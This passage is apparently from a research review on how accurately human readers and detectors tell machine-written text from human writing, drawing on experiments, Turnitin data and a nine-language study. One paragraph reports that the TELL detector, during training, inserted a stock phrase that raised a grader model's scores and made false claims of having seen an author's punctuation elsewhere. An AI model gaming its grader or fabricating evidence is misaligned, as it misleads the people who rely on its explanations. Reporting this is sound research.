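The interviewees largely agreed on what these features meant. They attributed good writing to people and faults to ChatGPT, which is a poor rule when the chatbot writes fluently. Detail probably failed as a clue because GPT-4 was working from the article and could pick up its particulars. One linguist thought they recognized an author's own style in an abstract that GPT-4 had written. Only the judgments based on sentence quality were right more often than chance, though the counts are tiny and one verdict can appear under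 several reasons.

### Lecturers who lean toward "human"

In an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke (2025), which Ramos summarizes, 63 German lecturers did a little better. They read excerpts in the style of German theses and recognized 57% of the machine-generated ones and 64% of the human-written ones. Detectors also did only slightly better than chance.

If every lecturer gave a definite answer, they correctly identified 57% of the machine-generated texts and wrongly flagged 36% of the human-written ones, so d′ is about 0.53 and c about 0.09. Their "machine" verdicts have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which is very weak evidence. In a course where one text in ten is machine-generated, about 15% of their accusations would be correct.

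The lecturers and the linguists were both right more often about human texts than about machine texts. So were the readers in *DEDICAITE*, a study of student and ChatGPT texts, who recognized 72% of the human texts and 58% of ChatGPT's. A tendency to answer "human" would produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that they know human writing better than machine writing.

### Sharing the wrong cues

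If linguists share an idea of good writing, readers in general may also share some of their mistakes. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested how many they share in six experiments with 4,600 people. The texts were short self-descriptions from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance platform Guru.com, mixed with imitations by GPT-2 and GPT-3 models that the team had trained further on profiles from the same sites.

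In the three main experiments, participants were right 51.7% of the time. A $3 bonus for getting nine of twelve right didn't help. Neither did telling participants after each answer whether they had been correct. (The median participant spent 14 seconds on a profile, so these are quick impressions.)

Readers shared some wrong ideas, but their agreement was slight, although Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), a news summary of the research, describes the pattern as low accuracy and high agreement. Accuracy was low, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.07. Since participants were suspicious of 46.2% of the profiles, two of them would agree by chance about 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.07 raises that to about 54%.

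To find the shared ideas, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspicious with those that distinguished the machine's profiles. The table shows how each feature changed the odds, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that a reader suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Grammar mistakes | +5% | −15% |
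| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No clear effect |
| Words about family | −9% | No clear effect |

Readers were right to suspect repetition and nonsense but gave them too little weight. They also suspected profiles with long words, which were more often written by people, and trusted contractions, which were more common in the machine's profiles. These clues are out of date, because models trained to imitate dating profiles write differently from current chatbots. *A moral Turing test*, an experiment with moral judgments by people and language models, also found readers relying on first-person cues. Those readers did beat chance, in an experiment that also included humanized model answers. The usefulness of a clue may depend on the genre.

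Grammar mistakes had a small effect on average, but participants disagreed about what the mistakes meant. Some thought they revealed a second-rate AI, and others thought they revealed a fallible person. Two readers could therefore notice the same missing verb and reach opposite verdicts, which would cancel out in the average.

Jakesch and colleagues then tested what happens when a machine exploits the ideas that readers do share. They generated many new profiles, used the earlier answers to predict which ones readers would find human, and showed a sample of those to new participants. Participants judged 65.7% of these selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Only about a third of the answers about the selected profiles were correct, but agreement rose because more readers were making the same mistake. Two readers would have agreed at least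 55% of the time.

### What triggers suspicion in public

People in experiments know that some of the texts are machine-generated. Amazon customers aren't told to look for anything, so their reviews show what makes readers suspicious unprompted. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers and used a language model to pick out 38 that accused the book of being machine-written. Dibia dropped two that made no such accusation, then had two models classify the main reason in each of the other 36.

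Eight of the 36 remaining reviewers cited the style, such as dashes and sentences built in threes, and seven cited shallow content. Another seven gave no evidence. Four complained of poor writing and two of factual errors, and one said that the book didn't sound like its author's earlier work. Of the seven who gave more concrete reasons, four pointed to visible AI output, such as a strange picture in a coloring book, and three doubted that the author existed.

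At least two of the accusations were false, since the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. These reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean that the writing was bad.

Reviewers' explanations for shallow writing also varied with the book's subject. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallowness, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, gardening or self-help. Reading about chatbots may bring them to mind as an explanation. Books about AI may also be more likely to be machine-generated, in which case the readers are using a sensible base rate. Dibia can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows which of the books contain machine text.

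The reviewers cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent chatbot users saw small errors as a sign of a person. Dibia suggests that some of the books may come from older or cheaper models whose writing is less polished. That could be true, but the measurements support the frequent users' view, because grammar mistakes pointed to a human author even in the profiles by GPT-2 and GPT-3.

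### Cues, their number and the cost of a mistake

Judges who give a reason for their verdict can still leave most of their reasoning unstated. They have to decide which features count as evidence, whether each suggests a human or a machine, how much evidence is enough, and how bad it would be to wrongly accuse a human author compared with missing a machine. Two judges who differ on any of these can reach opposite verdicts on a text they describe in the same words.

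A single comment can contain evidence for both verdicts. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) built a detector that marks passages in a text and writes a reason for each. They taught it the format with comments by the five frequent users. In one sample comment, the reader thinks that a person wrote an article about an AI system that steers worms toward food, because the article calls bacteria a tasty snack, describes the methods precisely and doesn't end with a bland conclusion. But the reader also finds it odd that everyone in the article is "Dr.", even the engineer, and the example marks this as evidence of AI. Another reader could give the titles more weight or overlook the phrase about bacteria.

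The number of cues matters because most cues are weak. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group of people label profiles without asking who wrote them. This group labeled 12.7% of the machine's profiles and 7.1% of the human ones repetitive, so a "repetitive" label has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Starting from even odds, it raises the probability of machine authorship to 64%. To be 90% sure, a judge needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes four independent cues of that strength (1.8⁴ is a little over 10). Independent cues are hard to find because vague text is often repetitive too. The linguists in the interviews each used three to five criteria, but a judge who counts vagueness, poor coherence and a lack of voice may be counting one impression three times. A chatbot reply accidentally left in a book can be stronger evidence than all of these cues together.

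How sure a judge should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the text is machine-generated, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a machine text. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is therefore the better choice only when

p > F / (F + M)

An editor who thinks a false accusation is as bad as missing a machine-generated text should act when the probability that a text is machine generated is above 50%, while a lecturer who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad should wait for 90%. They may both put the probability at 70% and still disagree about what to do, although people would probably describe this as a disagreement about the text.

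Creo and Ranganath's comparison of detectors shows how much this choice can affect the results. Given one machine-generated and one human text chosen at random, their own detector, TELL, scored the machine text higher 92.7% of the time, and another detector, MAGE, did so 91.3% of the time. When they set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts, TELL caught 63.8% of machine texts and MAGE caught 4.2%. The two detectors are almost equally good at ranking texts, but they should look very different to someone who cares most about false accusations.

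Researchers also choose how to score "not sure" answers. Jakesch and colleagues counted them as suspicion, so they were correct for machine-generated profiles and wrong for human ones. Casal and Kessler always counted them as wrong. A reader who often answered "not sure" would therefore get different scores in the two experiments.

### Whether an expert has to explain

Experts may reply that their skill is tacit. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule, and someone who has edited hundreds of chatbot drafts may recognize the next one in the same way. These experts would say that asking for reasons tests how well they explain their judgments, which is a different skill from making them.

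We can test judges' verdicts without asking for their explanations. The five frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study would have had the same record if they had written no comments. But we can trust their tacit skill because it was tested, and without a test nobody can tell such skill from a confident guess. In Casal and Kessler's interviews, the reason closest to a tacit sense was voice, and one in five verdicts based on it was correct.

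Jakesch and colleagues provide a larger comparison between intuition and stated criteria. Two or three labelers marked whether each profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without judging who wrote it. A simple rule, which called a profile machine-generated if at least one labeler had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive, was right 58.8% of the time. Readers who judged authorship directly were right 51.7% of the time. So people could see useful signs when asked about them, but did not use them well when deciding who wrote the text.

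Part of the rule's advantage comes from combining several people's labels. If no labeler gave both labels to the same profile, the rule would be only about 55% accurate with one labeler's labels. The participants were ordinary readers, so the comparison is weak evidence about people with years of practice. It does show that people's intuition can be less accurate than the signs they can notice.

Some experts do better when they look at the language. Doru et al. (2025) gave 35 experts in medicine and the humanities pairs of German texts and asked them to pick the one by ChatGPT. They could do so, mainly from style and coherence, and how well they knew the subject made no apparent difference. Because they had to pick one text from each pair, they didn't have to decide how much evidence was enough. In *DEDICAITE*, scholars outside the humanities recognized 75% of texts when given dedicated instructions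 and 59% without them. The study's two groups as a whole did not differ significantly (66% and 63.8%), but the subgroup result suggests that at least some of the skill can be put into words.

Reasons are also useful when a reader who has been accurate in the past starts making mistakes. Annotator 3, the frequent user who missed most of o1-pro's articles, left comments showing that informal writing caused the errors. An editor with only the verdicts would have seen more answers of "human" and could not have told whether the annotator was wrong or more of the articles were human.

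A convincing explanation doesn't make a verdict correct, though. Creo and Ranganath had five language models rank TELL's explanations against the frequent users' comments on 200 articles, and TELL's won 72.3% of the comparisons. The judges didn't know who had written the articles, so the rankings measured how convincing the explanations were, not whether they were true. The difference mattered during training, when TELL began adding a stock phrase about "a very common strong AI sign" to its explanations and the language model that graded them gave higher marks. TELL also produced claims to have seen the same author's punctuation in other texts. Creo and Ranganath changed the grading instructions to stop this.

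Reasons matter most to the person accused. Creo and Ranganath describe a professor who accuses a student because a detector reported "95% AI" and then can't defend the accusation at a hearing. Courts also want to examine an expert's method, as United States v. Van Wyk, discussed below, shows. But when Creo and Ranganath looked at texts that TELL had misjudged, they often couldn't find any specific sign of who had written them. An expert might judge such a text correctly and still have no evidence that the student could dispute.

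## Mixed authorship and short excerpts: what counts as the text being judged

In the experiments above, readers gave one verdict on each text, and nearly every text came entirely from a person or entirely from a model. A verdict is harder to interpret when a person begins a text and a model finishes it, or when the judge sees only an excerpt. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) asked players of an online game to find the sentence where a machine took over from a human writer.

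### Finding where the machine takes over

Each round used a passage of up to ten sentences, which the player saw one at a time. The player knew that a person had written the first sentence. In about nine out of ten passages, a language model took over at a random point and wrote the rest. A person had written the other passages in full. After each sentence, the player answered "human" and saw the next one, or answered "machine", which ended the round and revealed the true authors. Answering "machine" at the first machine-written sentence earned five points, with one point less for each sentence after that. Answering "machine" at a human-written sentence earned nothing.

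The passages were New York Times articles, presidential speeches, amateur stories from Reddit and recipes. The machine text came from GPT-2 and CTRL, which are tiny by today's standards. The players were students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. Some discovered that they could collect points by always choosing the last sentence. After Dugan and colleagues removed these players and balanced the boundary positions, 21,646 judgments remained.

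Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When a passage contained machine text, they stopped on a machine sentence 72.3% of the time. They averaged 2.08 points a round, compared with 1.31 for random choices.

The points and the 72.3% depend on patience as well as skill. A player who always waits for the tenth sentence will stop on a machine sentence in every passage that has one, and will average about 1.5 points without reading anything. Suppose two players notice the same odd phrase in the fourth sentence. One answers "machine" at once, and the other waits for confirmation until the seventh. If the machine took over at the sixth sentence, the first player gets nothing and the second gets four points. The players differ in threshold (c), and the scoring favors a high one.

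Players also varied widely in skill. Among those who completed at least 20 rounds, a few averaged more than 3.8 points. Agreement was low among all players, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.25, and higher among the top tenth, at 0.40. Dugan and colleagues suggest that good players make similar errors. But they counted two players as agreeing when both stopped on a machine sentence or both called the whole passage human, so players who are right more often will agree more often even if their errors differ.

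Students in one section of the course earned extra credit in proportion to their points and received a guide to spotting machine text. Their scores rose with practice (correlation 0.42), while scores in the other section, where students earned the same credit whatever they scored, did not (−0.06). Because the first section got both the incentive and the guide, the experiment can't fully separate their effects, although among the exit survey answers, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score.

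The reasons players gave show why length matters. Players averaged just over 2.5 points in rounds where they cited a lapse of common sense, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction, compared with 1.78 in rounds where they cited bad grammar. Readers can see a grammar mistake in a single sentence, but they have to compare two sentences to find a contradiction. For example, a recipe step that adds cream is suspicious only to someone who has seen that the ingredient list has no cream.

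These results are weak evidence about current models. Dugan and colleagues ran a second round with GPT-3. In six of its seven combinations of genre and settings, players averaged between 1.4 and 1.7 points, close to what they could have earned by always waiting. Scores for GPT-2's text in that round were also low and did not differ significantly from those for GPT-3's. Even when the passage switched to an unrelated news article, which should have been obvious, players in the main study averaged only 2.75 points.

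Later researchers gave the same task to software. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025) describes a version of the game's data that contains text from ChatGPT. It also describes a 2024 competition in which the winning team labeled each word fragment separately instead of giving the whole passage one label.

### How evidence accumulates with length

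Suppose each sentence of a text is 1.5 times as probable if a machine wrote it as if a person did, and the sentences are independent. A judge who starts with a 5% probability of machine authorship multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each sentence.

| Sentences read | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of machine authorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 29% |
| 10 | 58 | 75% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 99% |

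Two judges will therefore disagree if one reads five sentences and the other reads ten, even when they have equal skill, assume the same base rate and both answer "machine" whenever they put the probability above 50%.

Real gains are smaller because sentences by one writer are not independent. A writer who avoids contractions in the first sentence will probably avoid them in the tenth, so the tenth adds little evidence. If ten sentences carried only as much information as four independent ones, the probability would rise to 21%, rather than the 75% for ten independent sentences.

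Early experiments with human raters fit the general pattern that longer excerpts are easier to judge. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), raters first saw about a dozen words of a passage and then longer excerpts. Trained raters reached more than 70% accuracy on the longest. Crowd workers, whom the researchers tried first, did poorly. They cast over 70% of their "definitely" votes for "human", although half of the passages were machine-generated.

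Fraser and colleagues report that ChatGPT tends to write more than people do in response to the same prompt. A detector trained on such texts may treat length as a sign of machine authorship and wrongly flag long texts written by people.

### Is there always enough text?

Some researchers doubted that any amount of skill would be enough as models improved. Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that detection becomes impossible as machine writing approaches human writing. Their argument starts from the overlap between the two, which also sets the lowest possible error rate for the ideal judge that Schnell imagines. One minus the overlap is the total variation distance, TV. It limits A, the chance that the best possible judge ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one:

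A ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the overlap is 90%, TV is 0.1 and A is at most 0.595, little better than a coin flip.

That limit applies to a single sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that it weakens as samples accumulate. Given several sentences from the same source, the judge compares the probability of the whole collection under each kind of authorship, and the distance between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed for a given A is on the order of

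(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − A))

Halving the distance between the distributions of human and machine writing quadruples the number of samples required, while raising A from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it. Some finite number of samples is enough unless the two distributions are identical.

The theorem assumes that the samples are independent and that the judge has the same perfect knowledge as Schnell's, which nobody has. Chakraborty and colleagues relax independence in a second theorem, which allows sentences on the same topic to depend on one another. The required number of samples then grows with the number of sentences per topic and the strength of their dependence.

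*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that anyone can prompt a suspected chatbot for more text, but a teacher can't collect more samples of a single essay. Twenty passages from one book, as with the Orélien novel below, give a judge much more to read than the 50-word Kazakh excerpts in another case, but they are not twenty independent samples.

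Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. When they gave a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one, its A rose from 73% to 97%. They also estimated that the best possible A rises from 58% to 97% when the judge uses six-word sequences instead of single words. Part of the second rise is probably an artifact, because six-word sequences rarely recur. In collections of 500 passages, most of them will appear on only one side, whoever wrote them.

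The assumption that matters most for student essays is that every sample comes from the same source. Suppose a student writes five sentences and a model writes the next five. Each model sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of machine authorship, and each human sentence has a ratio of 1/1.5. Over the whole text the ratios cancel, so a judge who began at a 5% probability of machine authorship stays at 5%. A judge who reads only the last five sentences reaches 29%, and so comes closer to detecting the model's part despite having less text.

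### Tweets

A tweet is about the shortest text that people can judge. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, recruited 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label tweets about subjects such as Brexit and abortion. Each participant saw 30 tweets, half of them written by people, in five groups. The machine tweets came from the ordinary GPT-4o for 130 participants, and from a version the team had trained further on 2,000 real tweets for the other 120.

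Participants were right 61.2% of the time with the ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% with the adapted version. They expected machine tweets to be formal, grammatical, generic and full of emojis and hashtags. These cues helped them with the ordinary model but misled them with the adapted one.

Both figures exclude 94 of the 250 participants, who labeled at least one of two tweets as human even though both contained obvious chatbot boilerplate, such as an opening "As an AI assistant". Many of them were probably clicking without reading, so excluding them makes sense. The figures therefore describe attentive readers, and people scrolling through a feed would probably do worse.

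If the errors were evenly split between human and machine tweets, a "machine" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for the ordinary model and 1.2 for the adapted one. Fraser and colleagues suggest joining several posts by the same author to make up for their shortness. If a reader labels ten tweets from one account "machine" and the verdicts are independent, the probability that the account is automated rises from 5% to 83% for the ordinary model but only to 20% for the adapted one. The method also fails if a person writes some of the posts and a model writes the rest.

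### "Contains AI text" and "is AI text"

Two examiners might judge a 60-sentence essay in which a student wrote 42 sentences and ChatGPT wrote the other 18, in one block in the middle. One examiner asks whether the essay contains AI text and says yes. The other asks whether it is AI text, meaning that a model wrote most of it, and says no.

Suppose each examiner reads only ten consecutive sentences, chosen at random. About 47% of the possible excerpts are entirely the student's work, 18% are entirely ChatGPT's, and 35% are a mixture. Even examiners who never make a mistake would then often give opposite verdicts on the same essay.

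Turnitin's software checks student work for plagiarism and AI writing. The company's *Anniversary and number of papers reviewed sheds new light on data* covers more than 200 million papers submitted in the year after April 2023. The software flagged about 22 million of them (11%) as at least 20% AI writing, and about 6 million (3%) as at least 80%. If examiners used 20% as the threshold for containing AI text and 80% as the threshold for being AI text, some 16 million papers would meet the first but not the second.

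The question also changes the base rate. The invented judge from the first section gives "machine" verdicts with a likelihood ratio of 18. Such a verdict implies a probability of 69% if the base rate is 11%, but only 36% if it is 3%. An expert who estimates the base rate for one question and then answers the other will be much too sure or not sure enough.

Base rates also go out of date. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 had more than 80% AI writing. Using that base rate would raise the same judge's 36% to 76%. Part of the increase may come from the software, since the 3% came from the original detector and the 15% from the latest version. In July, Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reported that about half of the work checked showed at least some AI writing, and that 19.4% of the work at American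 institutions passed the 80% line. All of these numbers count what the software flagged, so they reflect its errors.

Lucky E. Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays through Turnitin, ranging from entirely human-written to entirely written by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. Its AI score was often too high when a model had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low when a model had written 70% to 100%.

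Errors like these matter most near a cutoff. An essay with 15% AI text may score above 20% and so appear in a report, while one with 85% may score below 80% and look like a collaboration. If this also happens with real student work, Turnitin probably overcounts papers that contain AI text and undercounts papers that are mostly AI text.

Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, replied that papers with more AI writing got higher scores, as they should. Johnston also said that a small set of artificially mixed documents may not represent real submissions, and that Turnitin doesn't report scores below 20%, to avoid unfounded accusations. The company says it keeps false positives under 1%. Atamhenwan found no false positives among the human essays, which is consistent with that claim but can't confirm it. Even if all 81 essays had been human, finding none would still be compatible with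 a false positive rate of nearly 4%.

A Turnitin score of 40% means the software attributes 40% of the text to a model. Other tools report the probability that the text is machine-generated, and readers can easily confuse that probability with a share of the text. In *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection*, a researcher tested five free detectors that report a probability on four versions of a letter. All five gave 0% to the researcher's own draft and to a version ChatGPT had lightly edited. They gave 89% to 100% to a version it had edited extensively, and 60% to 100% to one it had generated. Two of the detectors scored the extensively edited draft higher than the generated letter. This is only one letter, but the jump from 0% to at least 89% shows that such a percentage can't be used to measure how much the model contributed.

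### Asking for the kind of mixture

Letting experts answer "mixed" may not make them agree more. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, people rated texts with five degrees of AI involvement, from none to complete. They were right 19% of the time, about what guessing among five options would give. The table shows their verdicts on the two extremes.

| Text | Called human | Called a mixture | Called AI |
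|---|---|---|---|
| 30 written by people | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| 30 generated from scratch | 10 | 17 | 3 |

Nearly half of these 60 verdicts were "mixture", and all of those were wrong. The raters seem to have used it to mean "not sure". In their other verdicts, they called human texts AI more often than they did machine-generated ones. Their ratings also showed no agreement with any of the three detectors in the study.

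Software does far better on the simple question of whether a text was written by a human or a machine, but it also has trouble with mixtures. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the PAN competition. In one task, teams built detectors to answer the simple question. In the other, they had to assign each of about 141,000 documents to one of the six classes of human–AI collaboration described in the first section.

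The same team won both tasks. On the yes-or-no task, its detector averaged 0.99 over five measures of performance, with a false positive rate of 0.6% and a false negative rate (the share of machine texts it missed) of 1.8%. On the six-class task, it labeled 74% of documents correctly, and its F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the organizers' baseline. F1 combines the share of each class that a system finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

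Choosing among six classes is harder than choosing between two, and the training data were uneven, with only 1,368 of 288,918 examples in the class of machine text that a person had edited. But some of the difficulty comes from the labels, which are based on how a text was produced, not what it looks like. For one part of the test set, researchers had models polish human texts by changing a fixed share of the words, from 1% to 75%. All the results belong to the class "human-written, then machine-polished". A text with 1% of its words changed is almost identical to its original, which belongs to a different class, and no linguist could reliably tell them apart.

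Researchers also draw the lines between classes differently. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes: human, low-AI, high-AI and fully-AI. A model produced the low-AI texts by rewriting human documents sentence by sentence with minimal edits, so it may have changed every sentence. The fully-AI texts came from a model continuing a short opening from a human document. PAN puts texts like these in a class called "human-initiated, then machine-continued" and treats them as a form of collaboration.

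Labeling individual passages would avoid some of these problems. *READER* (2026) presents a detector that gives each text a single label, and it lists the single label as a limitation because, with mixed authorship, the more relevant question is which segments a person wrote and which a model wrote. That question is clearer, but short segments contain little evidence, so judgments about single sentences are less reliable than judgments about whole documents.

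### When a judge has to pick one of two

A judge can also compare two texts and say which one a person wrote. Bevendorff and colleagues rank the possible tasks by difficulty, from a pair in which exactly one text is human (the easiest) to a single text with nothing to compare it with (the hardest). Signal detection theory also predicts higher accuracy on pairs. A judge with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer gets 69% of single texts right, but 76% of pairs. The accuracy of experts who compared pairs therefore can't be compared directly with that of experts who judged texts one by one.

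The advantage depends on exactly one of the texts being human. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked people to choose when this was usually false. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with access to a chatbot. Twelve of them had read a warning that an AI detector would analyze their submission. Then 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons, each between a piece by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer on the same side of the question. They had to answer "Which one was written by a human?" without knowing that both writers had had access to the chatbot, and they couldn't choose "neither".

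Judges chose the warned writer's piece over the unwarned writer's 54.13% of the time. Most writers in both groups had pasted in at least one of the chatbot's replies almost word for word, so in most pairs the question of which text was human had no correct answer. Two judges who chose differently on such a pair would appear to disagree about authorship, although neither text was written by a human alone.

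The survey also showed judges only the first 150 words of each piece unless they opened the full text, and in 76.3% of comparisons they opened neither piece. If a writer composed the opening and pasted in a chatbot's text after it, the piece would look human to judges who read only the excerpt and less so to anyone who read on.

Tabach argues that the judges picked up on something that measurements of style missed, because the warned and unwarned pieces were alike in sentence length, vocabulary and pronoun use. A simpler explanation is that several warned writers gave up the chatbot altogether, while no unwarned writer did. One of them never sent it a message and wrote both pieces alone, and judges correctly picked those pieces as human in 133 of 178 comparisons (75%).

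Without that writer, the warned pieces' share falls to 52.11% of 1,821 comparisons. If all the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. They aren't independent, as Tabach acknowledges, because each judge made about eight comparisons and the same 41 pieces appeared repeatedly. The evidence that judges noticed anything in the remaining pieces is therefore weaker than the 7% figure suggests.

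## Native speakers judging text in nine languages, Arabic dialects and Hindi

Most of the readers described so far judged English, and the best of them were native speakers who also worked with chatbots every week. Their results can't show which advantage explains their success. This matters when someone needs an expert on a disputed text in Kazakh or Gulf Arabic, because a native speaker may not have read much model output in that language. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, by Wang and colleagues, is the broadest test of native speakers. It covers nine languages and appeared in its final form in July 2026.

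### Nineteen readers and nine languages

Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human performance, so they chose readers who all knew language models well and nearly all judged texts in their native language. (One of the two Kazakh readers was "proficient" in Kazakh.) The 19 readers were six fourth-year undergraduates with a year or two of research on recognizing machine text, three master's students, six doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers. The human texts came from 16 collections, including Italian crime reports, Chinese school essays and Kazakh Wikipedia. Eleven language models generated the machine texts. For some languages, these included both a general model such as GPT-4o and one built for that language.

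In 17 of the 21 tests, the reader saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Language | Texts | Readers per test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Summaries of peer reviews | 1 | 99.8% |
| Chinese | Online answers, school essays, government reports | 1 to 5 | 97–100% |
| Italian | Crime news | 1 | 88–100% |
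| Russian | News | 1 | 100% |
| Russian | Academic summaries, one at a time | 1 | 80.0% |
| Arabic | News | 1 | 92.7% and 100% |
| Arabic | Article summaries | 1 | 82.0% |
| Arabic | Dialect tweets, one at a time | 1 | 50.1% |
| Japanese | News | 2 | 86.4% or 62% |
| Hindi | News | 1 | 85.2% |
| Vietnamese | News summaries | 1 | 80.3% |
| Vietnamese | Wikipedia introductions | 1 | 50.7% |
| Kazakh | Wikipedia paragraphs | 2 | 79.7% |

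The average is 87.6%, which gives a test with 100 pairs the same weight as one with 1,000. Weighting every example equally gives about 85%. The paper reports 86.4% for Japanese in its main table but 62% in its appendix, so that result is uncertain. The average is 87.6% only if the Japanese figure is 62%, and would be 88.8% if it were 86.4%.

Most of the tests used pairs, so these percentages overstate how well the readers would do on single texts. The Kazakh readers' 79.67%, for example, corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, or about 72% correct on single texts. The Russian summaries appeared one at a time, but each came from a person, GPT-4 or a Russian model. If the three sources were equally common, always answering "machine" would have scored 67%, compared with the reader's 80%.

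The Chinese essays were a harder test because each pair could contain two human texts, one or none, so guessing would have given 25%. Three readers scored 96%, 96% and 99%. Two differences gave them some help. The models wrote on other topics, because the collection of human essays didn't include the assignments, and their essays often began with the word "title".

### Differences between languages

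Sixteen of the 21 tests had a single reader, and the genre and the models changed from one language to the next, so the table is weak evidence that Chinese is easier to judge than Kazakh. Even within Vietnamese, readers got 80.3% on news summaries and 50.7% on Wikipedia introductions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores in Vietnamese, Kazakh, Hindi and Japanese largely to Wikipedia, which appears so often in training data that models imitate it well. This explanation fits Vietnamese and may fit Kazakh, but the Hindi and Japanese texts were BBC news articles.

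Some of the high scores required little knowledge of the language. The reader who scored 92.7% on one set of Arabic news relied mainly on paragraph breaks, because GPT-4o divided its articles into sections and the human articles were solid blocks of text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting and converting the human texts may have stripped their layout. In Italian, the larger models put the headline between double asterisks and named the city first, which the reader noticed after only two or three examples. That reader did worst on Anita, a small model adapted to Italian, scoring 88% compared with 100% on GPT-4o.

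The Japanese texts lacked these clues because the researchers removed line breaks and stock opening and closing messages from both kinds of article. The text in a court or university dispute may well have been pasted into a plain document, which removes the same clues.

### Showing readers examples and telling models what to fix

Nobody told the readers what to look for, but in ten of the 21 tests they saw a few labeled texts before they began. Accuracy averaged 94.8% in those tests and 83.3% in the tests without examples (or 81.1% if the Japanese figure is 62%). Wang and colleagues conclude that examples raised confidence and accuracy, but the comparison is weak because the two groups of tests used mostly different texts. The two hardest sets, the tweets and the Vietnamese Wikipedia introductions, came without examples. Only the Chinese answers by GPT-4o were tested both ways, and accuracy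 on them was 99.6% without examples and 100% with them, so there was little room for improvement.

The readers wrote down what had given the machine texts away and used these notes to write new prompts for the models. The prompts asked for details such as names and dates, or ruled out bullet points and stock phrases. The same readers then judged new texts in 13 of the tests. Their accuracy on those 13 fell from about 88% to 72.5%, and in one set of Arabic news it fell from 92.7% to 52.0%.

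Readers with nearly identical earlier scores also differed more on the new prompts. Three readers of the Chinese answers had scored 99% or 100%, but they scored 93%, 81% and 99% on the new ones.

Readers could recover some of their skill through exposure. With the new Italian articles, the reader noticed after 10 to 20 examples that most began with one of a few stock openings, and after about 100 that the model rarely used the passive voice, which is more common in Italian than in English. The reader could recognize each model's own style only after more than 200. The Russian reader needed 50 to 70 texts to notice that the summaries kept citing a Smith and a Jones. An expert judging a single disputed essay has no such series to learn from, so two equally fluent experts may disagree because one has already read a hundred texts from the same model.

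Readers with similar accuracy can also have different standards for what still looks artificial. The three readers of the Chinese essays judged whether the old faults were gone from 200 new essays. Two said the faults remained in 39% and 40% of them, and the third said 66%.

### Tweets in four Arabic dialects

Arabic has a shared written standard, used in news and official documents, and many spoken dialects, which people also use in informal writing. Wang and colleagues took 300 human tweets in Egyptian, Moroccan, Levantine and Gulf Arabic. They then asked GPT-4o and Qwen2, a small Chinese model, for 300 tweets each, with prompts requesting a random tweet in a named dialect. One undergraduate judged all 900 tweets. The table below gives the dialects of the tweets, but the undergraduate's own dialect is unknown.

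| Dialect of the tweet | Human tweets recognized | GPT-4o recognized | Qwen2 recognized | All machine tweets recognized | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 52.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% | 56.0% | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Moroccan | 54.0% | 53.3% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Levantine | 69.3% | 14.7% | 58.7% | 36.0% | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Gulf | 81.3% | 26.7% | 30.7% | 28.7% | 0.33 | 0.73 |

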